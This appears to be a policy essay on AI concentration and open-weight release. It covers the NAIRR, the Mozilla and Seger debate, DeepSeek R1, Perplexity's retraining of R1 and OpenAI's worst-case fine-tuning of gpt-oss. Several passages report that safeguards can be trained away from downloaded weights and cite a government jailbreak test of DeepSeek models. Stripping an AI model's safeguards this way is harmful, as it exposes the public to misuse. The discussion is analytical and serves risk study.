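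Narechania and Sitaraman worried that the NAIRR might not be public at all. The plans allowed it to buy services from commercial cloud providers, which would send public money to the companies whose dominance it was supposed to reduce. The pilot depended heavily on such companies. Microsoft contributed $20 million in cloud credit, Nvidia contributed $30 million in computing and support, and Amazon, Google and OpenAI also took part. Their help let the pilot start quickly, but researchers who learn to work in Microsoft's cloud with donated credit may well stay as paying customers.

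The Trump administration kept the idea, and its July 2025 AI Action Plan called for a "lean and sustainable" organisation to run the NAIRR. A resource of this size can help outsiders examine models and train specialised ones, but it would have to be many times larger to constrain the prices charged by companies that each spend tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres.

### The case for open release

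Open release also reduces the cost of entry, because a newcomer can download a finished model instead of paying to train one. On 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit, Mozilla published a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The signatories, who included Yann LeCun of Meta and Andrew Ng, accepted that criminals could abuse open models and that careless developers could misuse them, but argued that the same is true of closed technology and that public access and scrutiny usually make technology safer. They called the idea that only tight private control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

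The signatories expected three benefits. Independent researchers could study the capabilities and harms of models without a company's permission. Regulators could more easily develop tools to monitor large systems. New companies would face lower barriers to entry. The signatories also warned that hurried regulation could concentrate power, a clear reference to the licensing proposals of the previous months.

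An example from FTC staff supports the argument that open models make it easier to enter the market. Companies had produced impressive closed models for generating images, and open ones became available to outsiders in 2022. People using ordinary computers then improved the open models so quickly that they overtook the closed ones that had inspired them. The example also supports critics of open models, because malicious users removed the limits on what the models could generate and made sexual images of real people without their consent.

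Mozilla's comparison with older software is weaker than it looks. If someone finds a flaw in an open-source web browser, the maintainers can repair it and users can install the update. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, pointed out that code and documentation can't show exactly how an AI model will behave in a particular situation. People reading the files might find a faulty line of code, but to find a dangerous ability they have to run the model and test it, which costs money.

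### The misuse objection

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), published a month before Mozilla's statement, Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI and her colleagues made the fullest case against openly releasing the most capable models. They argued that some models expected in the near future might be too dangerous to release this way. They did not object to open release in general, and thought it had brought great benefits for most software and most AI models.

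Their argument depends on the control a developer gives up when it releases the weights. Someone who has the weights can train away the safeguards, and can also train the model further on, say, virology papers, giving it abilities the developer never tested. If the developer later discovers a serious flaw, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone stop using the old one.

Seger and colleagues also argued that developers can achieve many of the aims of open release by other means. A company can give selected researchers deep access to a closed model, pay outsiders to find flaws, or release a model in stages and watch for problems. To spread the benefits and control of AI more widely, it could share its profits or let the public take part in decisions. But these substitutes depend on the developer's continued cooperation. OpenAI can cut off a researcher who publishes something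 embarrassing, while Meta cannot take back copies of Llama 2 that its critics have already downloaded.

Mozilla and Seger's group were often talking about different models. Mozilla's signatories could point to many useful models that had done little harm, while Seger and colleagues were concerned with a model that could, for instance, help a non-expert start an epidemic. Seger's group wanted developers to assess the risk of each model before releasing it. The American government took a similar approach. Biden requested a study of open weights in his executive order, and in July 2024 the Commerce Department concluded there was not yet enough evidence to justify restrictions. It recommended monitoring the risks and being ready to act.

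### What open release leaves in the same hands

Widder and colleagues questioned whether open models reduce concentration. They identified three things openness can provide. Transparency lets people inspect a model and how its developer made it, reusability lets them use it, and extensibility lets them build on it. Releases vary greatly in how much of each they offer, from those with data, code and full documentation to those with little more than a file to download. Meta called Llama 2 open source, but the Open Source Initiative said it was not.

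Even the most open release does not include the computers needed to train or run a model. A group that wants to train its own model, or a business that wants to serve a downloaded one to millions of people, still has to rent them, usually from a large technology company. Later users also have to build on the original developer's choice of training data. Widder and colleagues concluded that openness is necessary for a level playing field but far from sufficient.

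They also thought that a large company could gain power by releasing a model. If thousands of programmers build tools around its design, the company can use their work for free and influence the standards that others follow. They noted that some of the loudest demands to exempt open models from the EU AI Act came from large technology companies, which would be odd if open models threatened those companies. Two of the three authors, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, were well-known critics of the companies, but the leaked Google memo of May 2023 had described the same advantage approvingly and named Meta as the likely beneficiary.

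### The open-weight models of 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, tested many of these claims when it released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download, change and sell R1. The model came close to OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek also published its training methods, and other developers quickly began to copy them.

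DeepSeek's R1 is a good example of how an open model can be reused and extended. It avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Within a month of its release, the American company Perplexity had trained it further to answer such questions and released the result as R1 1776. Customers of a closed model with similar restrictions could not have removed them themselves. But Perplexity could correct only the bias it knew about. DeepSeek had not published its training data, so outsiders couldn't check what else the model had learned.

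Widder and colleagues claimed that, with few exceptions, only a few large technology corporations could create and deploy large AI systems from start to finish. DeepSeek's success counts against that claim. It was not one of those corporations, and it produced a model that customers wanted with far less computing power than Google or Microsoft had. It reported training V3, the model on which R1 was based, on 2,048 Nvidia chips, at a cost of about $5.6 million for the final run. That figure leaves out the earlier experiments, the staff and the purchase of the chips, so it doesn't show that a small start-up could have done the same.

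Microsoft and Amazon both offered DeepSeek's R1 through their clouds within ten days of its release. A cloud company earns money from hosting an open model no matter who trained it, and does not have to share the revenue with the developer. Open models therefore weaken companies that depend on selling access to closed ones, and may strengthen the companies that own the data centres.

Some Chinese developers, like their American competitors, are also backed by large technology companies. Alibaba, which runs China's largest cloud business and trains its own Qwen models, disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models. That is a larger share than Microsoft held in OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring. Chinese open models give customers elsewhere more suppliers, but they are not evidence that AI can be developed without large technology companies.

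The evidence on misuse is mixed. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models with a common trick for getting past safeguards. The most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre's mission includes promoting American AI, so it had a reason to publicise the contrast. But the result understates the problem that Seger and colleagues described, because someone who has a model's weights doesn't need a trick to get past its safeguards.

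How much harm an open model can do depends on its capabilities. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and computer hacking, as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the result was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and only slightly better at biology than other open models. OpenAI took this as a reason to release gpt-oss. The comparison is sensible for a single release, but it could justify a long series of them, each only a little more dangerous than the last.

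Open-weight models now trail the frontier by less than a year. If that continues, a hacking ability that leads a developer to restrict its closed model will soon be available to download, unless developers of open-weight models deliberately leave it out. Defenders can use the delay to fix software, but they can't fix human biology as quickly, so the objection to open release is stronger for models that could help make a pathogen.

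An American law against releasing open models would not bind developers in China, and might only ensure that the best open models were Chinese. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to release open models, arguing that these could become worldwide standards. Only an international agreement would fully solve the misuse problem, and the governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration did not attempt one.

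Companies can also stop releasing models whenever it suits them. In 2023, FTC staff warned of "open first, closed later" tactics, in which a company attracts users and data with an open product and then shuts out competitors. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta, the leading open-weight developer of 2023, would have to be careful about what it released, citing safety. Businesses that had built on Llama could keep the weights they had already downloaded, but to keep up with the frontier they would need another developer willing to pay for training and give away the resulting model.
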